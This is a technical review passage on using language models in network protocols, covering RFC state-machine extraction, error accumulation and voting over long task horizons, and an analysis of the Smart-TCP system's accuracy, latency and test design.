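Someone still has to turn the RFC into a table, and a model can help with that before the network runs. In the system by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5.1 reads an RFC about 30 sentences at a time and builds the state machine through tool calls. It adds the states first, then the transitions, and finally the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as that a mail client must have logged in before it can fetch messages. Code rejects malformed entries, such as a transition to a state that doesn't exist. A program called a model checker then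 explores the states the machine can reach and looks for deadlocks and broken invariants. If it finds any, GPT-5.1 gets up to three attempts to repair the machine.

On the 14 RFCs from the earlier benchmark, the system reached an average F1 of 0.97 for states and 0.61 for transitions. Gaps in the reference machines lower the transition score, since many of the extra transitions that the researchers inspected were correct.

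Ding and colleagues also planted faults in the RFCs, for instance by deleting a server's response or adding a way to bypass the login. The system detected 69 of the 84 faults. It missed some because GPT-5.1 never extracted the altered passage. The researchers suspected that the model also sometimes restored the correct behaviour from memory. On invented protocols, the system found 16 of 18 planted faults.

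A model checker finds contradictions within the extracted machine, but it can't detect a misreading that is consistent with everything else, so someone who knows the protocol still has to compare the table with the RFC. That check is needed only once per protocol version, whereas a language model that interprets the RFC during operation can make a new mistake with every packet.

### When the specification is ambiguous

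Some passages are hard for people too. Ginesin, von Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Analysis of SCTP*, found one in the specification of SCTP, an alternative to TCP that carries data in many video-call applications. When an SCTP connection opens, each side picks a random number, called its initiate tag, and sends it to the other. Every later packet to the side that picked the number must carry it in the header, where it is called the verification tag. This keeps out forged packets from anyone who doesn't know the tag.

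Suppose machine A has sent an opening INIT message with initiate tag i1. Before the connection is complete, A receives an unexpected INIT that appears to come from machine B and carries initiate tag i2. Under the RFC, A must reply "using the same parameters" as in its original INIT. A reader could take this to include the verification tag and put i1 in the header. The correct value is i2, because a packet must carry the tag its recipient chose.

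Ginesin and colleagues built a formal model of the wrong reading and found an attack that makes one side use the wrong tag. The Linux and FreeBSD implementations both follow the correct reading. An earlier gap in the SCTP standard did cause a vulnerability, because the standard didn't specify which verification tag belongs in the reply to a malformed INIT. Some implementations used the valid tag, which let an attacker close other people's connections with a single forged packet.

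A language model could search an RFC for passages like these and list the possible readings. It shouldn't choose between them during operation, because the two ends of a connection might choose differently. Ginesin and colleagues settled the question by asking the RFC's lead author, and proposed an extra sentence naming the correct tag. Once the answer is in the transition table, neither end has to interpret the passage again.

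Specifications don't have a rule for every event. One of the test runs by Ding and colleagues ended in a deadlock because the RFC for the file transfer protocol FTP doesn't fully specify what a client should do if the server closes the data connection too early. The client could try again, wait or report the failure, and the best choice may depend on the circumstances. A model might choose well here, but RFCLLM doesn't test this, because it takes the answer to every question from a reference machine and excludes error handling.

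## A million steps without an error: how mistakes accumulate and how voting removes them

An agent that reads a protocol's rules correctly still has to apply them thousands of times in a row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no errors drops below a chosen level.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

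By the product rule, a model with step accuracy p has a p^H chance of completing H steps without an error. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon, the number of steps the model can run at that rate:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 0.6931 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. A step accuracy of 0.999 gives about 693 steps. This increase in accuracy looks small on a test of single questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

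A network operator would want much better than even odds of success. For a 99% chance of completing a task without an error, an agent can take one step if its accuracy per step is 0.99, or ten steps if it is 0.999.

### Accuracy falls as the task goes on

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, which Sinha and colleagues tested with a simple task. They gave each model a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

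Step accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the input grew longer and partly because of the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. They did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the way it began.

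Step-by-step reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking models to recheck the total in each turn gave mixed results. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models that didn't reason.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single request. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions, so it could do only about 98 additions with a 99% chance of getting them all right.

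### What newer tests add

The strongest models of late 2026 still make mistakes on harder steps. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra repeatedly multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. The product rule gave a good estimate of how many 16-step chains would be correct, predicting 45% when 51 of 100 were. The error rate doesn't carry over to TCP acknowledgments, which are much easier to calculate.

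Assuming a constant error rate per step works badly for accuracy averaged over different models. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures, and average accuracy fell from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95. A constant error rate that gives 63% at five steps would give less than 0.02% at 95. The gap is probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones, two of which scored close to zero at every length.

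Keeping track of state seems to be harder for models than single operations. In the running-total task, models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to maintain a total. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) found the same weakness in a task closer to TCP. The model gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The tools did all the arithmetic exactly, so the model only had to call them in order and copy four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next.

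On one provider's servers, 21 of 34 completed runs gave the right fingerprint. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, though some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped. In the failed runs, the model miscopied a number, put the four numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated calls. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Deleting history had helped in Sinha and colleagues' task because the last turn contained the current total. A protocol agent can work without its history if code tracks the connection state and supplies the current version at every step.

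### One move per call

MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), works roughly this way. It completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

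Language models that played the puzzle in one go had failed after a few hundred moves at most. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) studied a ten-disk version with shuffled labels and concluded that the failures came from an accumulation of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Repetition can remove random errors.

MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. Because each call starts afresh, old mistakes and long transcripts can't build up in the context.

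Ordinary code then discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and calls the model again. A position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once counts as wrongly formatted. Each valid answer counts as one vote. The code keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other, and that answer becomes the move.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without step-by-step reasoning, and set k to 3. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

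A short Python program can do the same, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan. By the 3/n rule, the run implies an error rate per step after voting below about three in a million for this task. A single run is much weaker evidence of how often a complete run would succeed.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the probability is

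1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A task with n steps succeeds if every vote picks the right answer, which has the probability

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−n)

For p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p) / p is 1/99. The table shows what this means for 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
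| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99. GPT-4.1 mini did better than this example, with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand for short answers. With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

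Each step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 for p = 0.99 and k = 4, plus replacements for discarded answers. The lead k required for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Asking for several moves in one call would leave fewer rounds of voting, but long answers rarely match exactly, so the expected number of votes per round grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

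In the actual run, the first three rounds of voting settled the great majority of steps and accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A more accurate reasoning model would have needed fewer votes, but each vote would have cost more.

### When votes go wrong together

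These results assume that errors are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step, more votes make the result worse. Requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate but removed many of these double errors.

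Some remained. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for this step. In both, the model read one peg upside down and mistook its bottom disk for the top one. They found no reason why this position should be harder than the others.

Errors can be much more strongly correlated in other tasks. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that accepted or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions and programs. When they sampled the same model several times, it made errors on nearly the same items each time. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means fully shared ones, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than a single vote. The average correlation between models from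 different families was about 0.6.

With a correlation of ρ, the error rate of a majority vote doesn't fall to zero however many models take part. In Li and Hai's simplest model it approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.99 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.13%, or some 1,400 wrong steps in a million-step task. Judging a claim is a different job from making a prescribed move, and MAKER's success shows that its errors were far less correlated than this. But the comparison shows that a high average accuracy isn't enough to predict what voting will achieve.

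A rare shared failure can have the same effect. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which nine voters usually err independently but sometimes enter a common state that gives them all a different error rate. If this happened on one step in 10,000 and made each voter wrong 90% of the time, the majority would almost always be wrong on those steps, causing about 105 errors in the 20-disk puzzle.

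GPT-6 Astra's error rate also varied sharply from one number to the next in Zhao and colleagues' chains. Voting with 15 votes per step still gave no wrong decisions in a trial of 96 steps, but that trial was too small to rule out a true error rate of about 3%.

### Steps too hard for a vote

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where voting on isolated steps fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, only 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, each call gave the model the current position and a winning strategy, and the model returned one move and the new position.

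The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Because each call is isolated, such an error can't be undone. The next call treats the wrong position as correct, and nothing in its prompt shows the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Their remedy, also called LEAD, gives the model more context when a step looks difficult. It first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. Otherwise, it samples the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the process repeats until one answer leads by three votes.

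Starting earlier can help a lot. On its hardest step in the puzzle with 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The next table shows how often the smaller model o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per side | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
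|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 13 pieces per side, LEAD's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without the look ahead and to 0% without votes from the earlier starting position. At that size, LEAD used about seven million tokens per attempt, or 36,000 per move, compared with 7,700 per move for plain voting.

LEAD also identifies hard steps by disagreement among samples. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces per side, the first samples often agreed on a wrong answer, so the researchers had to increase the number of first samples to 70. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles.

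Ordinary code could fix many of these errors with less computation than voting. The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini mostly dropped a piece from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added one. Pushkin and Abbé didn't allow tools, because they wanted to test the models' own abilities. But a line of code that counts the cells would reject these positions, and code could also apply the chosen move.

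With a reliable check, the right answer doesn't need a majority. If a model is right 20% of the time and the check rejects every wrong answer, the model needs five attempts on average. Voting would almost certainly fail if the other 80% of attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

### Voting while packets keep arriving

Like MAKER's moves, protocol steps are small and need no history if code supplies the connection state. At 99% accuracy per step, the formula gives a 1,000-step session a 90% chance of having no errors with a lead of two votes, and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. These figures assume that no kind of step is hard for the model. If the model usually mishandles a rare combination of flags, voting will confirm the mistake in every session where that combination occurs. Code can easily check many protocol steps, and these checks can catch a mistake that every vote shares.

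Other remedies carry over less well to networks. LEAD can predict eight moves ahead because the player makes every move, whereas the next event in a TCP connection may come from the other machine, the application or a timer. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-6 Astra's work after every four steps and went back to the last correct state if the check failed. Only one of 100 chains went wrong, and the method used the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain, compared with 240 for 15 votes on each of 16 steps. But software can't take back a packet it has sent, so on a network the check has to come before the packet leaves.

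The puzzle also stays the same during voting, however long the voting takes. Three simultaneous calls take at least as long as one and triple the load on the server. At the speed of Smart-TCP's small model, a step like MAKER's step 10,241, which took three simultaneous votes and then 15 more one after another, would take about five seconds. That is too long for any near-real-time radio loop.

During a vote, an acknowledgment may arrive, a timer may expire or a radio channel may get worse. The winning answer then applies to an outdated state, and votes cast before and after the change may disagree even though each was right when the model gave it. The software can give all voters the same snapshot of the state and discard the result if the state has changed. On a busy connection, though, the state may change during every vote, and the agent would never act.

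## Smart-TCP: a language model that chooses TCP steps and leaves the sums to code

In Smart-TCP, a small language model decides each routine step of a TCP connection in a single call, without voting. Ordinary code does the arithmetic and checks the result before anything leaves the machine. Han and colleagues first posted the design in December 2025, and the figures here come from the October 2026 version. An earlier version lacked the rule checker and the tests of longer transfers, but its results for the 300 short sessions were the same.

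### One segment, step by step

Take the segment from the worked example earlier, with sequence number 4,294,966,900 and 1,460 bytes of data. It arrives in order on an open connection, and the correct acknowledgment number is 1,064. Smart-TCP would handle it in five steps:

1. The software collects the connection's stored state and history, the arriving segment, and any action the local side wants to take, such as closing the connection. It writes all of this into one JSON object, a text format with named fields.
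2. A classifier, which is a small neural network with three layers, sorts the situation into routine or unusual. Unusual cases go to a model with seven billion parameters. This one is routine, so it goes to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion.
3. The small model produces a JSON object with five entries: an action (FORWARD), the next state (ESTABLISHED), the flags (ACK), the payload length (0, since a bare acknowledgment carries no data) and an arithmetic task (CALCULATE_SEQ_ACK).
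4. The arithmetic unit takes the name of the task, reads the numbers from the stored state and the arriving segment, and computes the sequence number and the acknowledgment number.
5. A rule checker compares the proposed step with rules drawn from the TCP standard. If the step passes, the software assembles and sends the segment and stores the new state, from which the next decision starts.

The model never writes a sequence or acknowledgment number. The unit's work and parsing the JSON add about 3 milliseconds, far too little time for a second model call. The results therefore evidently go straight into the outgoing segment, so the model cannot miscopy them.

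The model still writes one number, the payload length, and its choice of task determines what the unit computes. If it chose NONE when an acknowledgment was due, the unit would compute nothing.

Han and colleagues used 25,167 records from ISCX-VPN2016, a public collection of recorded network traffic, for training and testing on routine traffic. A recording shows which packets a machine sent but not what state its TCP program was in, so they wrote a script that reconstructed the states in each connection. They then trained the small model to produce the recorded decision from the reconstructed situation.

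The script inferred the local action from the packet that the model had to predict. A real TCP program also receives requests from its application to send data or close the connection, so some of this information is legitimate. But a hint taken from that packet may be more precise than anything a live program would have, which could make the test easier than the real decision.

### With and without the arithmetic unit

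To see what the unit contributes, Han and colleagues compared Smart-TCP's small model with models that wrote every field themselves. The table shows the models that had the same kind of fine-tuning (further training on examples with correct answers). A packet counts as correct only if all its fields are right.

| Model | Next state | Flags | Acknowledgment number | Whole packet | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
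| Qwen2.5 0.5B with arithmetic unit (Smart-TCP) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 318 ms |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B alone | 100% | 100% | 89.09% | 89.09% | 315 ms |
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 100% | 90.91% | 79.09% | 68.18% | 287 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 100% | 100% | 91.52% | 91.52% | 1,065 ms |

For the standalone Qwen model and the largest Llama model, whole-packet accuracy equals accuracy on acknowledgment numbers. Every packet they got wrong therefore had a wrong acknowledgment number, and exact arithmetic could remove all these errors. The one-billion-parameter Llama model would gain less because it also got about one in eleven sets of flags wrong. Even with perfect numbers, at most 90.91% of its packets could be correct.

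Fine-tuning was as necessary as the arithmetic unit. Without it, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model given only a few examples in its prompt got 91.82% of states, 80.61% of flags and 48.79% of acknowledgment numbers right. An arithmetic unit would have corrected its numbers, but about one packet in five would still have had the wrong flags.

The percentages also indicate that the test used 330 packets, the smallest total for which every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of packets. That is a small part of the routine test data, which should contain about 5,000 records. On 330 packets, the standalone Qwen model made 36 errors and the largest Llama model made 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both models make far too many errors for TCP, and the comparison doesn't show that the Llama model, which is 16 times as large, is any better at this arithmetic.

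All these models date from 2024, and none is large. The strongest models of 2026 would probably get more of the acknowledgment numbers right, but they would take longer, and code computes the same numbers exactly in far less than a millisecond.

### From 89% per packet to 23% per session

Han and colleagues then connected two copies of Smart-TCP, one as client and the other as server, and ran 300 complete sessions of 11 segments each over a simulated link with no packet loss. A session succeeded only if both sides passed through the right states and every segment had the right flags, payload length and numbers. The next table compares the results with those of two standalone models.

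| Phase | Segments | Smart-TCP | Qwen2.5 0.5B alone | Llama 3.2 1B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 3 | 100% | 93.33% | 96.67% |
| Data transfer | 4 | 100% | 23.33% | 3.33% |
| Close | 4 | 100% | 96.67% | 90.00% |
| Whole session | 11 | 100% | 23.33% | 0% |

Nearly all of the standalone Qwen model's failures were in data transfer, a pattern the product rule does not explain. With 89.09% accuracy per packet and independent errors, the model would complete 0.8909^11, or 28%, of its sessions, which is close to the reported 23.33%. But the same assumption gives success rates of 71% for handshakes and 63% for both data transfers and closes, which are far from the actual figures.

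It works better to apply the rule to each phase separately. If errors within data transfer are independent, the accuracy p per segment satisfies

p^4 = 0.2333

which gives p = 0.695, or about 70%. The same calculation gives 97.7% per segment for the handshake and 99.2% for the close. Averaged over the 11 segments, that makes 88.0%, about one percentage point below the measured packet accuracy of 89.09%. Independent errors within each phase, with a much higher error rate in data transfer, are therefore enough to account for both figures.

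The difference between the phases probably comes from the arithmetic. While a connection opens or closes, an acknowledgment number is usually the received sequence number plus 1. During data transfer, the model has to add the length of the data instead, a number of up to four digits that often requires carrying.

Han and colleagues explain this differently, saying that continuous updates to the acknowledgment number amplify single-packet errors. The figures can be explained without amplification, and the scoring may have ruled it out. The paper describes the standalone models' results as grouped, with a phase counted as successful if all its segments matched a reference output. This suggests that the researchers took predictions for single packets and sorted them into sessions afterwards. If every prediction started from the correct connection state, an early mistake couldn't affect a later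 one.

In a live connection, a model that stored its own wrong number would start the next step from a false state, which might lower its success rate below 23%. But TCP would recover from some wrong acknowledgments by resending data, and the session could still deliver everything. The live success rate might therefore be higher or lower than the grouped score, which measures how often 11 packets in a row were right.

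### Thirty sessions or three hundred

Han and colleagues give 300 sessions as the basis for the whole table, but the standalone models' figures suggest a test of 30. The percentages 93.33, 96.67, 90.00, 23.33 and 3.33 match 28, 29, 27, 7 and 1 out of 30. With 300 sessions, all of these counts would have to be multiples of ten, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The packet comparison also fits the smaller number, since 330 packets would make 30 sessions of 11. Both sets of results for the standalone models therefore probably come from the same 30 sessions, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

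If it is right, we can check directly where the errors fell, without assuming they were independent. The Qwen model got 36 packets wrong. Two failed handshakes account for two to six of these, and one failed close accounts for one to four. Most of the errors, between 26 and 33, were therefore in the 120 data-transfer segments, so accuracy there was between 73% and 78%, a little above the estimate of 70%. The 36 errors were spread over 23 failed sessions, about one and a half per session, rather than concentrated in a few.

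The smaller number of sessions also makes the 23.33% less precise. Seven successes in 30 sessions give a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 42%. Even the top of that range is far below Smart-TCP's result, so the advantage of the arithmetic unit doesn't depend on which session count is right.

### What 300 perfect sessions cover

The upper bound of about 1% on Smart-TCP's failure rate, calculated earlier with the 3/n rule, applies to whole sessions. If each of the 3,300 segments in the 300 sessions counted as a separate trial, the bound would be about 0.09% per segment.

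They probably shouldn't count that way, because every session followed the same prescribed sequence of handshake, data transfer and close, so the model had to make much the same 11 decisions 300 times. The random starting numbers, drawn from 8,388,608 upwards, made the sessions differ mainly in their arithmetic, which the model doesn't do. Long numbers are harder to add, so these were a useful test for the standalone models, but in Smart-TCP they mostly tested the unit that does the arithmetic.

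Even for the unit, the sessions probably didn't test the most awkward case, in which sequence numbers pass the end of their range. With four full-size data segments per session, the chance that this happened in any of the 300 sessions is only about one in 2,400. This gap matters little for the unit, because a programmer can prove its code correct, but no comparable proof exists for the model's choice of state and flags.

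Longer transfers give a better idea of how reliable the whole system is. In another simulation without packet loss, Smart-TCP completed all 200 transfers of 32 KiB (32,768 bytes) but failed on four of 200 transfers of 128 KiB, a completion rate of 98.0%.

The two results are compatible with a constant failure rate per byte. If 2% of the longer transfers fail, about 0.5% of transfers a quarter as long should fail, and there would be a 36% chance of 200 such transfers all succeeding. At that rate, a 10 MiB download, 80 times as long as the 128 KiB transfer, would succeed about 20% of the time. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only four failures. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% figure runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the success rate for 10 MiB anywhere between 2% and 64%. Ordinary TCP software routinely transfers files of this size without a protocol error.

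### Possible overlap between training and test packets

Han and colleagues trained on 80% of the records and tested on the other 20%, but they don't report whether they kept packets from the same connection in the same set. If they didn't, the accuracy figures for single packets and for the classifier could be high partly because the models had seen a test packet's neighbours in training.

Such overlap has inflated results in a related field, encrypted traffic classification, where a model identifies the application or website a packet belongs to. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-examined models with reported accuracies of up to 98%. When they kept all packets of a connection on the same side of the split, accuracy on a task with 120 websites barely reached 40%. The datasets these models had used included ISCX-VPN, the source of Smart-TCP's routine records.

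The size of the effect varies greatly, though. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested one classifier on two collections. In the first, each recording contains one application's traffic. The classifier's average F1 score there was 0.992 with a random split and 0.567 when each recording was entirely in the training set or the test set. The second collection is a month of traffic from a national backbone. The score there was 0.78 whether the split was random or grouped by day, and fell to 0.588 only when the test connections went to servers absent from the training data.

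Any such effect is probably small for Smart-TCP's states and flags. Unlike a website's traffic patterns, TCP's rules are the same for every connection, so a model gains little by recognising a particular connection. Leakage is more likely to affect payload lengths, because an application may repeatedly send blocks of the same size. Familiar connections could also have made acknowledgment numbers easier for the standalone models to predict. If so, the arithmetic unit's real advantage is larger than the table shows. The live sessions avoid this problem because the two agents generated their packets during the test.

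The classifier's score is harder to trust. The classifier correctly sorted 99.94% of test records into routine and unusual, but the routine records came from ISCX-VPN2016 and the unusual ones from CIC-IDS-2017, a collection for studying network attacks. Traffic from two collections can differ in many ways unrelated to anomalies, such as the machines involved or the software that processed the recordings, so a classifier could score highly by learning which collection a record came from.

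Sharma and colleagues found such a shortcut in their own data after merging two collections. The transport protocol field was 0 in 11,985 rows, and 99.9% of those rows belonged to a single class. The 0 meant only that one of the preprocessing scripts had failed to read the field. They propose training a simple decision tree on one identifying field at a time to see how well it predicts the label, which takes seconds. If one such field separated Smart-TCP's routine records from its unusual ones, the 99.94% would be little evidence of how the classifier handles live traffic.

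However, a modest error rate would not be disastrous. A routine packet sent to the large model by mistake takes about a second instead of a third of a second, and may still get the right response. It is more dangerous to send an unusual packet to the small model, which was trained only on normal traffic.

### A third of a second per decision

Smart-TCP takes an average of 318 milliseconds per decision on a high-end graphics card, almost all of it spent running the model. Even the fastest decision took 302 milliseconds. The design saves time because giving the arithmetic to code allowed Han and colleagues to use a small model. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 3.35 times as long and still got one packet in 12 wrong.

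The other side's retransmission timer determines whether it can tolerate a delay of 318 milliseconds. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, 2011) specifies that a sender sets this timer to a smoothed average of recent round-trip times plus a margin for their variation, and should round any value below one second up to one second. A single Smart-TCP decision fits well within that minimum. The eight-billion-parameter model takes longer than one second on an average packet, although the timer would lengthen as the sender measured the slow responses.

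Queues can use up the spare time. If packets from four connections arrive together and the small model handles them one after another, the fourth acknowledgment leaves after about 1.3 seconds. By then its sender may have sent the data again, which gives the model another packet to process. Long, variable delays also lengthen the sender's retransmission timeout, so it takes longer to detect a real loss.

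In the transfer tests, an ordinary 32 KiB transfer without any loss took a median of 21.85 seconds. Data arrived at an average of 1.46 KiB per second, slower than over a dial-up modem of the early 1990s. If the segments were full-size, the transfer needed 23 of them. About 69 model calls fit in 21.85 seconds, or three per segment, which would be consistent with one call to send the data, one to acknowledge it and one to process the acknowledgment.

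Han and colleagues call the small model's path "fast" only in comparison with the large model's, and they do not claim that it is ready for real traffic. Their plans include smaller models and caching, but the model would have to be more than 25,000 times as fast to keep up with a busy gigabit link.

### What the model adds to a routine step

On the routine path, the model reproduces what ordinary TCP code already does, as the making of its training data shows. The researchers used a script to work out the connection states from recorded traffic, and they derived the arithmetic tasks from TCP's rules. A score of 100% on the next state means the model's answer matched the script's every time. Code that can produce the right answers for training could also produce them during operation, in microseconds and without occasionally getting a state wrong.

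Han and colleagues compared Smart-TCP only with other language models, and they leave a comparison with mature TCP software for later work. Their results show that a language model works much better with an arithmetic unit than without one, but not whether using a language model improves a TCP connection.

Smart-TCP justifies using a model by citing situations that fixed rules handle badly, such as a reset that looks valid on its own but contradicts the history of a healthy connection. This supports using the large model, which handles the unusual cases, but not the small one. The classifier could pass routine packets to an ordinary TCP program and send only the unusual ones to a language model. Since Smart-TCP already keeps the connection state in code, the program and the model could work from the same record. This would keep any benefit of the large model and cut a third of a second from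 the handling of almost every packet.

Adapting the protocol without rewriting it is a weak reason to use the small model. The current prototype doesn't update its models during operation, and retraining them would take new examples with correct answers. Routine steps also leave very little to adapt, because both ends of a connection have to follow the same rules, and even a clever departure from them would confuse the other end.

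TCP leaves room for choice in congestion control, which sets how fast to send when many connections share a link. There is no single right answer, and conditions change constantly. Two earlier systems, TCP ex Machina and PCC, generated or adapted their sending policies to meet a performance goal without a language model. Smart-TCP doesn't yet control its sending rate this way, and its language models handle the part of TCP where the standard already specifies most of what to do.

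## Smart-TCP under anomalies and packet loss

Real connections also receive stray resets, malformed flags and reports that the other machine has run out of buffer space. Smart-TCP's classifier sends such cases to the larger of its two language models, Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues fine-tuned it to choose one of four actions:

- FORWARD treats the segment as valid and carries on with the connection.
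- DROP ignores the segment and sends nothing.
- RST aborts the connection with a reset.
- TRIGGER_PROBE asks the other machine whether it can take more data.

If the action needs an outgoing segment, the arithmetic unit fills in the numbers. The rule checker then returns one of three verdicts. "Accepted" lets the action go ahead, "replaced" substitutes another action, and "unsupported" means that the rules and the recorded state do not support the action.

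Exact numbers can't replace this check, since the arithmetic unit computes them just as accurately for a wrong reset as for a right one.

### One zero window, condition by condition

Every TCP segment carries a window, the number of further bytes that the machine that sent it will accept. If the application on the receiving machine stops reading, the buffer fills up, the window drops to zero, and the other side has to stop sending new data. Once the buffer has room again, the receiver announces a larger window in a bare acknowledgment. TCP doesn't resend bare acknowledgments, so if the network loses this one, both machines could wait for each other forever. To prevent this, the blocked sender transmits a zero-window probe, a small segment that the receiver must answer with its current window.

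Suppose machine A is sending a file to machine B. B's latest segment has acknowledgment number 50,000 and a window of zero, and A still has 8,000 bytes to send. The model proposes TRIGGER_PROBE. Under the standard edited by Eddy, the proposal has to meet these conditions:

| Condition for a probe | Recorded state | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A may still send data on this connection | ESTABLISHED | yes |
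| B's current window is zero | 0 | yes |
| A has data to send or resend | 8,000 bytes | yes |
| The zero window has lasted one retransmission timeout | 1.2 seconds, with a timeout of 1 second | yes |

The probe is due, and the arithmetic unit gives it sequence number 50,000. If the zero window had lasted only 0.4 seconds, the probe would be premature, but its sequence number would still be 50,000.

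A reset would also get an exact number here, but it would end a healthy connection. The standard requires A to keep the connection open as long as B answers the probes. *TCP Sender Clarification for Persist Condition* (Bashyam, Ramaiah and Jethanandani, 2011) gives the example of a printer that runs out of paper. Someone may refill the tray minutes, hours or days later, and the print job should then continue over the same connection.

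The application or the operating system may still abort such a connection. An attacker can tie up a server's memory by opening many connections, requesting large pages and then not reading them. TCP's rules don't specify which connections to abort, and the decision can often wait a second or two for a model. But it depends on how much memory the server has left and what its other connections are doing, while Smart-TCP's model uses only the state and history of a single connection.

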